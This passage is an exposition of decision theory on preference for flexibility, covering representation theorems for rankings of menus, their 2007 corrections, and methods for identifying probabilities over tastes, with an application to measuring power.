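We can replace convex menus with their support functions without losing information, by standard results in convex geometry. Different convex menus have different support functions. If one menu contains another, its support function is at least as high at every taste. Mixing two menus mixes their support functions in the same proportions, because a person choosing from the mixture can take the best item from each menu.

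The mixture theorem again provides a value V for menus that respects mixing. The theorem requires convex menus, because mixing nonconvex menus in two stages can give a different set of lotteries from mixing them in one. We can now treat V as a function W of a menu's support function. If we assign value 0 to the lottery in which every prize is equally likely, W is linear, which means that mixing two support functions mixes their values and scaling a support function scales its value.

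If there were only ten possible tastes, the proof would be complete, because a support function would be a list of ten numbers and any linear rule for turning ten numbers into one is a weighted sum. For infinitely many tastes, the corresponding result is the *Riesz representation theorem*. By this theorem, any linear rule that assigns numbers to continuous functions, and always assigns small numbers to small functions, is an integral with respect to a measure. A measure assigns a weight to each set of tastes, as a list of weights does when there are finitely many.

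But the Riesz theorem applies to rules that cover all continuous functions, and so far W covers only support functions. Dekel and colleagues first extend W to scaled differences of support functions. If f = r(σ_A − σ_B) for menus A and B and a positive number r, they let W(f) = r(V(A) − V(B)). Functions of this kind can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. To extend W to all continuous functions, we need to know that W(f) can't be large when f is small.

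Monotonicity guarantees this. Consider a round menu, centred on the lottery that gives every prize the same probability. It extends equally far in every direction, so its support function is a constant. If f is never greater than 0.01, then it lies below the constant function 0.01, and by monotonicity W(f) is at most 0.01 times W(1), the value of the constant function 1. The same reasoning applied to −f gives a lower limit. A result called the Hahn–Banach theorem then extends W to every continuous function, and the Riesz theorem gives

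V(A) = ∫ σ_A(s) μ(ds).

This is Kreps's formula with an integral instead of a sum. For each taste s, we take the expected utility of the best lottery in A, then add these up using the weights in μ. Monotonicity also makes all the weights non-negative, because raising the best expected utility available in a menu for any group of tastes can't lower the menu's value.

*Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) adds an axiom ensuring that only finitely many tastes have weight, so we can return to an ordinary sum. The formula adds a menu's best utility under some tastes and may subtract it under others, but no subtraction is needed when the ranking is monotone.

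### What each axiom contributes

The proof needs independence to make V affine under mixing. It also uses independence to replace menus with their convex hulls, but indifference to randomization is enough for that step. If we replace independence with indifference to randomization, we can therefore still describe menus by their support functions. A menu's value then depends only on the best expected utility it offers under each taste, though perhaps in a more complicated way. Dekel and colleagues distinguish several representations by how the aggregator combines these utilities.

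All of them require a complete and transitive ranking with at least one strict preference. They also require continuity, which means that if menu A ranks above menu B, any menu close enough to A also ranks above B. Two menus are close if every lottery in each is near some lottery in the other. The table gives the remaining axioms, including corrections published in 2007.

| Representation | How the best expected utilities combine | Further axioms |
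|---|---|---|
| Weak | In almost any way, as long as every taste matters to some comparison | Indifference to randomization |
| Ordinal | By any strictly increasing function | Monotonicity, and independence for pairs of menus where one contains the other |
| Additive | By a sum or integral, possibly with negative weights | Independence, and a stronger form of continuity |
| Additive with a positive measure | By a sum or integral without negative weights | Independence and monotonicity |

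Someone whose ranking of menus is continuous, and who doesn't mind whether they can randomize over the options, already ranks menus as if they had a set of possible expected-utility tastes in mind. But the weak representation hardly limits how they use those tastes, and even allows them to judge a menu by the taste it satisfies least.

Ordinal submodularity, the second of Kreps's axioms, is missing from the table because it follows from the others. Suppose that A ties with A ∪ B. We want to show that adding B to A ∪ C gains nothing either. Compare these two mixtures:

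- half A and half A ∪ B ∪ C
- half A ∪ B and half A ∪ C

Every lottery in the mixture of half A and half A ∪ B ∪ C is also in the mixture of half A ∪ B and half A ∪ C, so by monotonicity the second mixture is at least as good as the first. Since A ties with A ∪ B, independence lets us replace A ∪ B with A in the second mixture without changing its rank. So half A and half A ∪ C is at least as good as half A and half A ∪ B ∪ C. By independence, A ∪ C is then at least as good as A ∪ B ∪ C. Monotonicity gives the reverse ranking, so the two menus tie. Dekel and colleagues credit Klaus Nehring with the critical step in this argument.

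### Why the tastes are unique

Under Kreps's theorem, 2,744 collections of tastes are compatible with the ranking by length. With menus of lotteries, a ranking that has a weak representation with finitely many tastes is compatible with only one collection, provided that each taste obeys expected utility and affects some comparison. If there are infinitely many tastes, the collection is unique apart from limit points.

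We can see why by drawing the case of three prizes. The lotteries form a triangle, and the indifference curves of an expected-utility taste are parallel straight lines across it. Suppose two formulas fit the same ranking, and one uses a taste t that the other lacks. We can draw a menu as a polygon with one edge for each taste in either formula. Each edge lies along an indifference line for its taste, and every lottery that is better according to that taste lies outside the polygon. If we remove the edge for t and extend the neighbouring edges until they meet, the menu gains a small corner. The corner contains lotteries that are better according to t than any in the original menu, but none that are better according to the other tastes, because their edges still bound the menu.

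The formula without t gives both menus the same value, so the person must be indifferent between them. The formula with t must therefore also give them the same value, which means it puts no weight on what t gains. Dekel and colleagues show that essentially every comparison where only t is affected reduces to a case like this. So t never matters on its own, which contradicts our assumption that every taste in the formula does. The even chance of a or b at the start of this section was such a corner, since it benefited one taste in set 2 and none in set 1. We can't add corners to menus of definite dishes, because three dishes make only seven menus.

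Once we know the tastes, we have little freedom in how to combine them. We can relabel the tastes, or double one of the utilities and have the aggregator halve it, but these changes make no real difference. If a ranking has an additive formula, every weak representation of it is also additive, up to an increasing transformation of the total. We can also tell whether each taste counts positively or negatively, which was impossible with Kreps's menus.

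This makes it possible to compare people. Dekel and colleagues prove that if adding options to a menu makes a second person better off whenever it makes a first person better off, the second person's formula must give positive weight to every taste that the first person's does (again apart from limit points). So a stronger desire for flexibility now corresponds to a larger set of tastes.

All of this assumes that tastes obey expected utility, but someone could have a settled taste that doesn't. For example, a diner might not care whether they get steak or chicken but hate not knowing which it will be. They value a lottery by how far its probability of steak is from one half, and a menu by its best lottery. In our formula, the menu's value is the larger of h − 0.5 and 0.5 − l. This looks like the ranking of someone with two tastes, one for steak and one for chicken, who counts only the taste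 that the menu satisfies better. Dekel and colleagues mention this possibility in general terms, as a limit on their further result that the expected-utility tastes are the smallest collection that can explain a ranking with a strictly increasing aggregator. Independence excludes this diner, because they rank steak alone equal to chicken alone but an even chance between them below both.

Uniqueness also requires knowing how the person ranks every pair of menus, but in practice we would see only a few choices. Payró (2019), in *Revealed Preference and the Subjective State Space Hypothesis*, works out when a finite list of choices between two menus could come from an additive formula with a positive measure. The test mixes all the chosen menus in some proportions and the rejected menus in the same proportions. Such a formula fits exactly when no choice of proportions puts the mixture of chosen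 menus inside the mixture of rejected ones.

The test is easy to apply with two prizes. Suppose someone chooses [0.4, 0.6] over [0.5, 0.9], and also [0.5, 0.7] over [0.2, 0.6]. Neither choice is odd by itself, since the first fits a person who cares mainly about chicken and the second a person who cares mainly about steak. But together they fail the test, because a half-and-half mix of the rejected menus, [0.35, 0.75], contains the same mix of the chosen ones, [0.45, 0.65]. In the formula, the first choice requires b to be more than three times a, and the second requires a to be more than three times b.

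Payró also shows that if any such formula fits, then one fits with no more tastes than there were observed choices. So we can never learn from finitely many choices that someone has infinitely many possible tastes. If all the menus we observe contain only definite options, the choices fit an additive formula for lotteries exactly when they fit Kreps's, so expected utility adds a restriction only when some of the observed menus contain lotteries.

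### The 2007 corrections

Two of the theorems in the 2001 paper were false as stated. In a corrigendum written with Todd Sarver, Dekel and colleagues give a counterexample to each and repair both. They also fix a smaller error in the scaling of each taste's utilities.

One of the false theorems was the ordinal one. Its original axiom, weak independence, covered only strict preferences. It required that if adding options improves a menu, then the improvement survives when we mix both versions with a third menu. The authors believed that this would make ties survive too. Jacob Sagi found a ranking where they don't. Take three prizes and two tastes:

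| Prize | Taste 1 | Taste 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 2 |

Sagi values a menu by multiplying the best expected utilities under the two tastes. The menus {a} and {a, b} both have value 0, because the best expected utility under taste 1 is 0 in each. But b is better than a under taste 2, so a strictly increasing aggregator would have to give {a, b} a higher value. Choosing different tastes doesn't avoid this, because the expected-utility tastes are unique. The ranking satisfies all the original axioms but has no ordinal representation.

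Mixing each menu half and half with {c} breaks the tie. The first mixed menu contains only an even chance of a or c, which has expected utility 1 under both tastes, so the menu is worth 1. The second also contains an even chance of b or c, which has expected utility 1.5 under taste 2, so that menu is worth 1.5. The corrected axiom requires that a menu and a larger menu containing it, if tied, still tie after mixing. The theorem holds with this change.

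The other false theorem was the additive one. Christopher Chambers noticed that the original proof assumed that W assigns small numbers to small functions, which can fail for rankings that aren't monotone. The corrigendum describes a ranking built from an infinite sequence of tastes, the nth at a distance of 1/n² from their limit. A menu's value is the sum, over all the tastes in the sequence, of the difference between its support function at that taste and at the limit. The sum is finite because the support function changes by no more than the distance between two tastes, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. The ranking satisfies independence and continuity, but to write it as a measure, we would have to give each taste in the sequence a weight of 1 and the limit a weight of minus infinity.

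This ranking lacks *Lipschitz continuity*. A value function has this property if there is some number N such that the values of two menus never differ by more than N times the distance between them. In the counterexample, a corner on the menu can change the menu's value by any multiple of the corner's size, if the corner is small enough. The authors add an axiom to exclude this. Roughly, when two menus are close together, we can always make one at least as good as the other by mixing a little of some good menu into the first and a little of some bad menu into the second, in amounts proportional to the distance between them. With this axiom, the general theorem is correct: a ranking has an additive representation, with weights of either sign, if and only if it is complete and transitive and satisfies continuity, nontriviality, independence and the new axiom.

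A monotone ranking automatically satisfies the new axiom. In the proof by Dekel and colleagues, the good menu is the menu of all lotteries, and the bad menu contains only the lottery that gives every prize the same probability. If two menus are close, every lottery in one is near a lottery in the other, so mixing a little of the good menu into one and a little of the bad menu into the other is enough to make the first mixture contain the second. By monotonicity, the first mixture is then at least as good.

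The corrected theorem needs no extra condition for monotone rankings. A ranking of menus of lotteries has an additive representation with a positive measure if and only if it is a *weak order* (a complete and transitive ranking) and satisfies continuity, nontriviality, independence and monotonicity. The supplement shows that a weaker form of continuity is enough. Since having more options presumably can't make anyone less powerful, this version applies to power, and the error in the original proof doesn't affect it. Someone who accepts the other axioms but doubts that power has an additive formula must therefore reject independence.

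## Why the weights on tastes are not probabilities

As with the steak and chicken diner, each positive weight in a monotone ranking's additive formula combines a probability with a utility, and we can't separate the two from the ranking alone. So even if we divide the weights by their total to make them add up to 1, as probabilities do, we can't read them as the person's beliefs about what they will want.

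With two prizes, a menu is worth a·h + b·(1 − l), where h is the best chance it offers of prize 1 and 1 − l is the best chance it offers of prize 2. Suppose a = 2 and b = 1. All three of these people rank menus by that formula:

| Person | Chance of wanting prize 1 | Value of getting it then | Chance of wanting prize 2 | Value of getting it then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2/3 | 3 | 1/3 | 3 |
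| Ben | 1/2 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Cleo | 1/10 | 20 | 9/10 | 10/9 |

Ana thinks she is twice as likely to want prize 1 as prize 2, and would care equally about getting whichever she wanted. Ben thinks he is equally likely to want either prize, but getting prize 1 when he wanted it would matter twice as much to him. Cleo will probably want prize 2, but if she wants prize 1, she will want it badly. Multiplying the chance of wanting each prize by how much getting it would then matter gives weights of 2 and 1 for all three people, so they rank all menus the same way.

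The same thing happens with any number of tastes. Let p(s) be the probability of taste s, let u(β, s) be the utility of lottery β under that taste in some standard unit, and let k(s) be the scale, which says how much one unit matters to the person. Then

V(A) = Σ p(s)·k(s)·max u(β, s),

where the maximum runs over the lotteries β in A. Now choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and change the scales to p(s)·k(s)/q(s). The product of probability and scale stays the same for every taste, so every menu keeps its value. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, prove that with finitely many tastes this is essentially all we can change. We can also multiply every product by the same number or add a constant to the utilities, but neither affects the ranking. So the ranking shows which tastes have some chance of occurring, but it fits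 any chances above zero.

The products of each taste's probability and utility scale are enough to predict which restaurant a diner will book. But to decide how much steak to buy, the restaurant's owner needs to know how often the diner will order it, and the products alone don't determine that.

### Bets on rain and bets on steak

Savage infers probabilities from bets. If someone would rather win $10 if it rains tomorrow than $10 if it stays dry, we conclude they think rain is more likely. This inference assumes $10 is worth the same to them in either weather.

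Tsakas (2025) gives an example where the assumption fails. A neurological disease has left a man completely paralysed, and he may recover within the next year. His wife would value extra money more if he recovered. Suppose she thinks he has a 40% chance of recovering, and that money would be worth twice as much to her if he did. A bet on his recovery is then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to her, and the same bet against it is worth 0.6. An observer who assumed that money had the same value to her either way would conclude that she gives his recovery a probability of 0.8/1.4, or about 57%.

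In menu choice, tastes play the role that states such as the weather play in Savage's theory. Having steak on the menu is a little like a bet on wanting steak, except that the prize is steak, which is worth more to a diner who wants it. If every dish were worth the same under every taste, the diner would have no reason to want flexibility. As Dekel and colleagues point out, the theory depends on values varying with tastes, which is the kind of variation Savage's method has to rule out.

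We can't get around this by paying the diner $10 if they turn out to want steak, because tastes are private and the diner could say they wanted steak even if they didn't. *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty* (Karni and Safra, 2016) contrasts tastes with ordinary states such as the weather, which anyone can observe.

Even Savage's probabilities depend partly on the convention that utility doesn't vary with the state. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski 2013) discusses a closely related theorem by Anscombe and Aumann, in which the probabilities are unique only under that convention. No axiom about choices can guarantee that utility is constant across states. Choices can show that someone prefers $10 to nothing in both rain and sunshine, but not that the $10 matters equally in both. Edi Karni and several coauthors have therefore warned against treating Savage's probabilities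 as a person's true beliefs. The convention is at least plausible for bets on the weather, but for tastes we need to hold something else constant or get more data.

### A yardstick that no taste changes

Dekel and colleagues suggest adding money to the menu. Suppose the diner doesn't know what they will feel like eating but does know how much they will value money. Each item on the menu now consists of a dish and a payment, and the formula becomes

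V(A) = Σ p(s)·max [U(dish, s) + M(payment)].

M doesn't depend on s, so we can no longer rescale the utilities under one taste without changing what money is worth under that taste.

We can then measure the probability of wanting steak directly. Suppose a menu offers steak and chicken, and ordering the steak comes with a 10% chance of winning $20. If the prize is too small to affect what the diner orders, they benefit from it only on evenings when they want steak. If the chance came with either dish, they would benefit every evening. So if the diner is indifferent between a 10% chance with steak alone and a 9% chance with either dish, they must think they will want steak nine times in ten. We don't need to know how much they like steak or value $20, since both cancel out.

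Dekel and colleagues only sketched this method and left the axioms for later work. Schenone (2016), in *Identifying subjective beliefs in subjective state space models*, proved their conjecture that the probabilities are unique if utility is the sum of two parts, one of which is the same under every taste. The method requires a ranking of menus whose items combine dishes with money, but it doesn't require observing what the diner orders.

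Savings can play a similar role. In *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, Krishna and Sadowski (2014) study people who repeatedly decide how much to consume and how much to save. Their tastes for consumption change between periods, and the changes are temporary given the observable state of the world. Today's taste therefore affects how much they enjoy spending today, but not how much they value what they save. As a result, how they would trade present against future consumption reveals both their beliefs about their tastes and how much they discount the future. To learn this, we need to know how they rank whole consumption plans over an infinite horizon, which is far more information than a ranking of menus for one evening.

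### Signals that change the odds

Sadowski's own method uses events that everyone can observe and that make some tastes more likely than others. In the main example, a retailer signs a contract with a supplier today and will place an order tomorrow. By then the retailer will know whether demand is high or low, but the supplier won't. Both will see whether consumer confidence is high or low, so the contract can offer one menu of orders if confidence is high and another if it is low.

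Suppose that each level of confidence has a probability of one half, and that the items on the menus are lotteries over a large delivery and a small one. A retailer facing high demand will pick the item with the best chance of a large delivery. Improving that chance by one percentage point on the high-confidence menu adds

1/2 × (probability of high demand when confidence is high) × (one percent of the gain from a large delivery)

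to the value of the contract. Improving it on the low-confidence menu adds the same thing with the other probability. The gain from a large delivery appears in both, so it drops out when we compare them. If one point on the high-confidence menu is worth as much to the retailer as two points on the low-confidence menu, then high demand must be twice as likely when confidence is high.

We can do the same for small deliveries. Suppose this shows that low demand is a third as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. If x is the probability of high demand when confidence is high and y is its probability when confidence is low, we have

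x = 2y and 1 − x = (1 − y)/3.

The only solution is x = 0.8 and y = 0.4. We have found the retailer's beliefs about demand without assuming anything about how a large delivery in good times compares with a small one in bad times.

If the retailer could learn nothing about demand from consumer confidence, both ratios would be 1 and any probability would fit. Sadowski proves that the beliefs are unique exactly when the observable states lead to as many linearly independent distributions over tastes as there are tastes. This requires at least as many observable states as tastes. An equivalent condition on the ranking is that if merging two menus gives something better than one of them alone in some observable state, then one of the two menus is strictly better than the other in some state, possibly a different one.

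This method makes its own assumption about utility, that confidence affects only how likely high demand is and not how much a large delivery is worth when demand is high. A retailer who thought demand was independent of confidence, but expected to earn more on every sale in confident times, could make some of the same trade-offs. Sadowski shows that we can always describe the retailer's choices between contracts as if the assumption held, provided they satisfy the usual axioms, so those choices can't tell us whether it is true.

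We also need the probabilities of high and low confidence, and if past data don't supply them, we have to infer them from choices too. Sadowski does this with prizes that the retailer ranks the same way in every observable state, such as a dollar and nothing, and assumes their value doesn't depend on the state.

### Watching what people choose

A simpler idea is to observe what people choose later. If we gave Ana, Ben and Cleo a menu with both prizes on a hundred occasions, we would expect Ana to take prize 1 about 67 times, Ben 50 times and Cleo 10 times. These frequencies give us the probability of each taste but don't measure how much the person cares under that taste, while the ranking of menus gives us only the product of the two. Ahn and Sarver prove that with both kinds of data, the probabilities are unique and we can compare the strength of a person's desires under different tastes.

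One formula can explain both the ranking of menus and the later choices from them only if two conditions hold. First, if adding an option improves a menu, the person must sometimes choose that option from the larger menu. Second, if they sometimes choose an added option, adding it must have improved the menu, unless they chose it only to break a tie. When the first condition holds but the second doesn't, the person has some tastes at the moment of choice that they didn't foresee.

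Neither condition constrains how often the person chooses an option. Suppose Ana has misjudged herself and takes prize 1 only 50 times in a hundred. Her choices still satisfy both conditions, and the combined formula represents her in the same way as Ben, who has correct beliefs and cares more about prize 1. Ahn and Sarver call the match between beliefs and frequencies a normalization, though they find it more compelling than assuming constant utility because it relies on observable choices. It gives us the probability that someone will choose an option, but we have to assume that they expected to choose it that often.

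Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested the two conditions on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The workers added pairs of three-digit numbers. A "low" contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, a "high" contract paid $0.40 for 50, and a "flex" contract let workers choose either target after starting. Each worker first completed a session of up to 15 minutes under each contract, in random order. They then chose between pairs of contracts, with small payments added to one side or the other, and did a last session under one of the contracts they had chosen. Dean and McNeill counted a preference as strict if the worker would give up at least a cent for it.

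Of the 239 participants, 124 passed checks for careless answers. Of these 124, 43 (35%) strictly preferred the flex contract to both others, about twice the share we would expect if people had picked at random among the transitive patterns of answers. Only 7 strictly preferred a contract with fewer targets to the flex contract, and 11 gave intransitive answers.

The workers who would pay for an option were also more likely to use it:

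| Option added by the flex contract | Used by those who would pay for it | Used by those who would not |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sums for $0.20 | 37% | 9% |
| 50 sums for $0.40 | 77% | 42% |

The second condition also held fairly well. Among workers who did 20 sums under the flex contract, 83% would pay to add that target to the high contract. Among those who did 50, 71% would pay to add that target to the low contract. Leaving out workers who were indifferent between all the contracts raises these figures to 96% and 83%.

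In a second experiment, the number of sums needed for the higher payment was sometimes random, and workers learned whether it would be 30 or 70 only after choosing a contract. Of the 61 workers who passed the checks, 41% wanted flexibility when the target was random, compared with 23% when it was always 30 and 16% when it was always 70. This is good evidence that uncertainty makes people want flexibility, but the experimenters created the uncertainty, and it was about the job rather than the workers' tastes.

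These results support the link between wanting an option and using it, but we can't infer any individual's probabilities from them. Each worker made only one choice under the assigned flex contract, so Dean and McNeill had to pool the choices of different people. The 37% in the table is the share of a group who chose the lower target, not the probability that each of them would choose it. The workers also made these choices before they ranked the contracts, so some may have paid for an option because they had just used it. The amounts they would pay are also as ambiguous as any other weight. Someone who gives up 4 cents to have the lower target available may expect to gain 8 cents from it half the time, or 16 cents a quarter of the time.

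Even a long record of one person's choices might mislead us about their tastes, because people also vary their choices for other reasons. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same question several times in a row and told them it would repeat. A large majority still gave different answers, although their tastes had little time to change. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the result and found that the difficulty of the task couldn't explain it. Some people may like to mix their choices, but in Adeney's (2026) experiment less than 15% of observations fitted a preference for mixing, while about 75% fitted models in which choice is random. Choice frequencies can therefore be a poor guide to tastes even when they predict choices well.

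### Asking people to compare tastes

Karni and Safra get the missing information from hypothetical questions. We could ask Ana and Ben to imagine that a fair coin toss will decide which prize they want, but that they must choose a prize before the toss. Ana would be indifferent, since getting what she wants always matters equally to her. Ben would choose prize 1. We could then lower the probability that the coin makes him want prize 1 until he was indifferent too, which happens at one third, because 1/3 × 4 equals 2/3 × 2. We would then know that getting prize 1 when he wants it matters twice as much to him as getting prize 2 when he wants that.

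The question gives the probabilities of the tastes, so the person's own beliefs about them don't affect the answer, which reveals only the scale of the utilities. We then divide each product from the menu ranking by its scale to get the person's probability for that taste. For Ben, dividing 2 by 4 and 1 by 2 gives a probability of one half for each taste.

Karni and Safra assume that a person has two rankings, one of menus and one of lotteries that specify both a state of mind and what the person gets in it. Both rankings satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and they agree with each other when two alternatives differ under only one state of mind. Under these assumptions, the probabilities are unique if every state of mind matters.

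We can't observe the second ranking in behaviour, because people don't choose their moods. Karni and Safra accept that people can express it only in words. Their example is someone who says they would rather listen to Beethoven's Ninth in a good mood than to Mozart's Requiem when depressed. Many economists distrust this kind of statement, since nothing happens to a person who answers carelessly. But the method only requires people to be able to say that they care more about getting what they want on some days than on others, and most of us seem able to do that.

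### Choosing a scale

We could also skip the extra data and choose a common scale, for example by making the best prize worth 1 and the worst worth 0 under every taste. The weights then become unique, and dividing them by their total gives a probability distribution. But a different scale would give a different distribution.

Suppose there are ten prizes and two tastes. Only one prize satisfies the narrow taste, while any of five satisfies the broad one. A person ranks menus by a formula that gives the two tastes equal weight when utilities run from 0 to 1. Here are the weights for this same ranking under three conventions. For the second and third, we first shift each taste's utilities to sum to 0.

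| Convention | Weight on the narrow taste | Weight on the broad taste |
|---|---|---|
| The best prize is worth 1 more than the worst | 50% | 50% |
| The squares of the utilities sum to 1 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| The absolute values of the utilities sum to 1 | 26.5% | 73.5% |

The broad taste has more prizes far from its average utility, so the second and third conventions shrink its utilities more, and its weight has to grow to compensate. All three conventions are reasonable, and two appear in this literature. Dekel and colleagues used absolute values in 2001, while Ahn and Sarver use squares. The three conventions agree when there are only two prizes, so it is easy to overlook that we have chosen one.

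Ahn and Sarver obtain a unique probability distribution from the ranking of menus alone when they use squares to fix the scale of the utilities. The distribution is a step in one of their proofs, and they don't treat it as the person's beliefs. Each number in it is a taste's probability times the scale of its utilities, divided by the sum of these products over all tastes.

Using money as a yardstick is also a choice of scale, and it gives real probabilities only if money has the same value under every taste. Suppose this method gives a diner a two-thirds chance of wanting steak, but a glass of wine is worth $6 to them on steak evenings and $3 on chicken evenings. With wine as the yardstick, the weights would be 2/3 × 6 = 4 and 1/3 × 3 = 1, and the chance of steak would come out at 80%. The diner prefers more money to less and more wine to less on every evening, so we can't tell from their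 ranking which yardstick to trust. Sadowski mentions a similar problem with using prizes to find the probabilities of observable states. Two sets of prizes can each pass the test for a yardstick even though the combined set fails it, and they then lead to different results.

### Goals that nobody will have

Someone who asks whether a large fortune or a cabinet seat confers more general power has a ranking of positions, and perhaps an additive formula with a weight on each goal. They would need one of the repairs to turn these weights into a probability distribution over goals. But the goals are hypothetical, because the question isn't about what a particular minister will want next year, and nobody will draw a goal at random and act on it.

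Ahn and Sarver's method doesn't work here because there are no later choices to count. Krishna and Sadowski's doesn't either, because it requires a person whose tastes keep changing as they consume and save. We could instead survey the goals of actual ministers and millionaires, which would give us real probabilities, but from the survey and not from the ranking. Someone who thinks general power includes the ability to do things people rarely want to do could reasonably refuse to use the survey's probabilities.

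Sadowski's method might work if the goals belonged to a future office-holder. An election result is observable and makes some goals more likely than others, so we could ask people to rank arrangements that give the next minister one set of powers if the left wins and another if the right does. But if we consider every goal a person could have, whether or not anyone ever has it, no observable event changes how likely each goal is.

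Using money as a yardstick raises a different problem. An extra million dollars is worth a lot to someone who wants to win an election and very little to someone who wants to live as a hermit, and a measure of power should take such differences into account. If we assumed that money was equally valuable for every goal, we would be assuming much of the answer to how much power a fortune confers. Any other resource we might hold constant, such as time or legal authority, has the same problem.

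Karni and Safra's questions are the best fit because they are about hypothetical situations. We could ask someone to imagine that a coin toss will decide whether the holder of a position wants to change the tax law or to be left alone, and then ask which of the two they would rather make sure the holder could do. Their answer, together with their ranking of positions, would let us separate the probability of each goal from its importance. The answers may be less reliable than in the original setting, though, because most people have been in both good and bad moods and can compare them, but few have had both of these goals.

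Some people may be unable to say how important one goal is compared with another, apart from how likely each is. They can still rank every position, and their ranking can still satisfy all the axioms for menus, since none of the axioms requires that judgment. Such a person has a set of goals with a weight on each, and could divide the weights by their total and call the result a goal distribution. But another person with exactly the same ranking could scale the goals differently and report different probabilities, and no comparison of positions would show that either was wrong.

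## What can be ranked without weighing goals

We can compare some positions without weighting goals by likelihood or importance. If anyone, whatever their goal, could do at least as well in one position as in another, then the first position confers at least as much power as the second.

Under the *unanimity ranking*, menu A is at least as powerful as menu B when, under every possible taste, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B. This is the domination relation from Kreps's proof, except that we start from the tastes instead of from ties between menus. The ranking leaves two menus unranked if A's best option is better under some tastes and B's is better under others.

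Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, calls this ranking effective freedom and illustrates it with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some nights Kamala wants dancing and ranks four films w, x, y, z from best to worst. On other nights she wants fights and ranks them in reverse. Although her preference between any two films depends on the night, she ranks many pairs of menus the same way on both kinds of night. For example, she always prefers the menu {w, z} to {x, y}, because w is the best film for dancing and z is the best for fights.

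How many menus we can compare depends on which tastes we count as possible. If only one taste is possible, we can rank all menus by their best options. If any ordering of the options is possible, one menu is at least as powerful as another only if it contains every option on the other, since someone might like a missing option best. Foster adapts an intermediate case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which everyone agrees that three options are great and three others are bad, but people may order the options within each group as they like. A menu with at least one great option then ranks above every menu with none.

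Sen also proposed a stricter ranking, which requires a single option in A to be at least as good as everything in B under every taste. This ranking can't compare {w, z} with {x, y}. As Foster explains, it suits people who have to choose an option before they know their taste. Someone who holds a position usually knows what they want to do with it, so the unanimity ranking fits power better.

### Containment

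If menus contain lotteries and every expected-utility taste counts as possible, the unanimity ranking makes menu A at least as powerful as menu B exactly when the convex hull of A, including its limit points, contains the convex hull of B.

A menu's support function gives the highest expected utility the menu offers under each taste. Menu A ranks at least as high as menu B in the unanimity ranking when A's support function is at least as high as B's at every taste. This holds whenever the convex hull of A contains the convex hull of B.

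For the other direction, suppose B contains a lottery β outside the convex hull of A. With three prizes, we can draw a straight line across the triangle of lotteries that separates β from the hull. (With more prizes, we need a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.) This line is an indifference curve for some expected-utility taste that favours β's side. Someone with that taste prefers β to everything in A and does better with B, so A isn't at least as powerful as B.

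If steak and chicken are the only prizes, a menu is an interval of probabilities of steak, and to rank two menus without weighing goals we only need to check whether one interval contains the other. Neither [0, 0.5] nor [0.25, 0.75] contains the other. A steak lover prefers the second, which offers up to a 75% chance of steak instead of 50%, while a chicken lover prefers the first, which offers chicken for certain instead of at most a 75% chance of it.

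We can't treat the menus [0.25, 0.75] and [0, 0.5] as tied. The interval [0.25, 0.76] contains [0.25, 0.75] and is slightly more powerful, so if the two menus were tied, [0.25, 0.76] would have to rank above [0, 0.5] too. But the chicken lover still prefers [0, 0.5] to [0.25, 0.76].

Gaps like this are common. If we draw the four endpoints of two intervals at random, one interval contains the other only a third of the time.

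### Filling the gaps

An additive formula with positive weights agrees with the unanimity ranking wherever that ranking compares two menus, and it also ranks every pair that unanimity leaves unranked. With two prizes the formula is a·h + b·(1 − l), where a and b are the weights on the tastes for steak and for chicken. It gives [0, 0.5] a value of 0.5a + b and [0.25, 0.75] a value of 0.75a + 0.75b, so [0, 0.5] ranks higher if b is larger than a and lower if b is smaller.

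Someone may be willing to give a range for the weights without choosing exact numbers. Let w be steak's share of the total weight, a/(a + b). We can rank one menu at least as high as another if it scores at least as high for every w in the range. A wider range lets us rank fewer pairs of menus.

| Menus compared | w anywhere from 0 to 1 | w from 0.4 to 0.6 | w exactly 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] and [0.25, 0.75] | Unranked | Unranked | [0.25, 0.75] is higher |
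| [0, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.9] | Unranked | [0.1, 0.9] is higher | [0.1, 0.9] is higher |
| [0, 0.5] and [0.4, 0.6] | Unranked | [0, 0.5] is higher | [0, 0.5] is higher |

In the second row, moving from [0, 0.5] to [0.1, 0.9] gives the steak lover 0.4 more and the chicken lover 0.1 less, so it is an improvement whenever the steak lover's share is above 0.2. A person who thinks the two tastes deserve roughly equal weight can therefore rank these menus without choosing exact weights.

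Foster describes a similar range of rankings for freedom. At one end, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed fixing a utility function and a probability for each taste, then taking the expected value of the best option. Arrow thought that a concept of freedom with any operational meaning "must lead to a complete ordering". Foster worries that such comparisons may depend too much on the exact probabilities, and suggests checking whether they hold for every assignment of probabilities in some set. If the set includes all possible assignments, only the comparisons in the unanimity ranking hold.

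*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) studies this kind of ranking for any objects we can mix, including convex menus. One object is at least as good as another if every function in some set gives it at least as high a value. The paper notes that incompleteness in choices under uncertainty can come from a person's beliefs, their tastes, or both. A range of weights on tastes can likewise have either or both sources. Someone whose weight on wanting steak ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 may be unsure how often they will want it, or how much it will matter when they do.

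### Indecision about options and flexibility about menus

A person may rank every pair of menus and still be unable to compare the options on them. Koida (2018), in *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, gives the example of someone choosing between sunscreen and an umbrella before knowing the weather. They can't say which is better, but they would certainly like to have both available. Koida models such people with two rankings: a ranking of lotteries, which may be incomplete and which nobody else can observe, and a complete ranking of menus, which others can observe from their choices.

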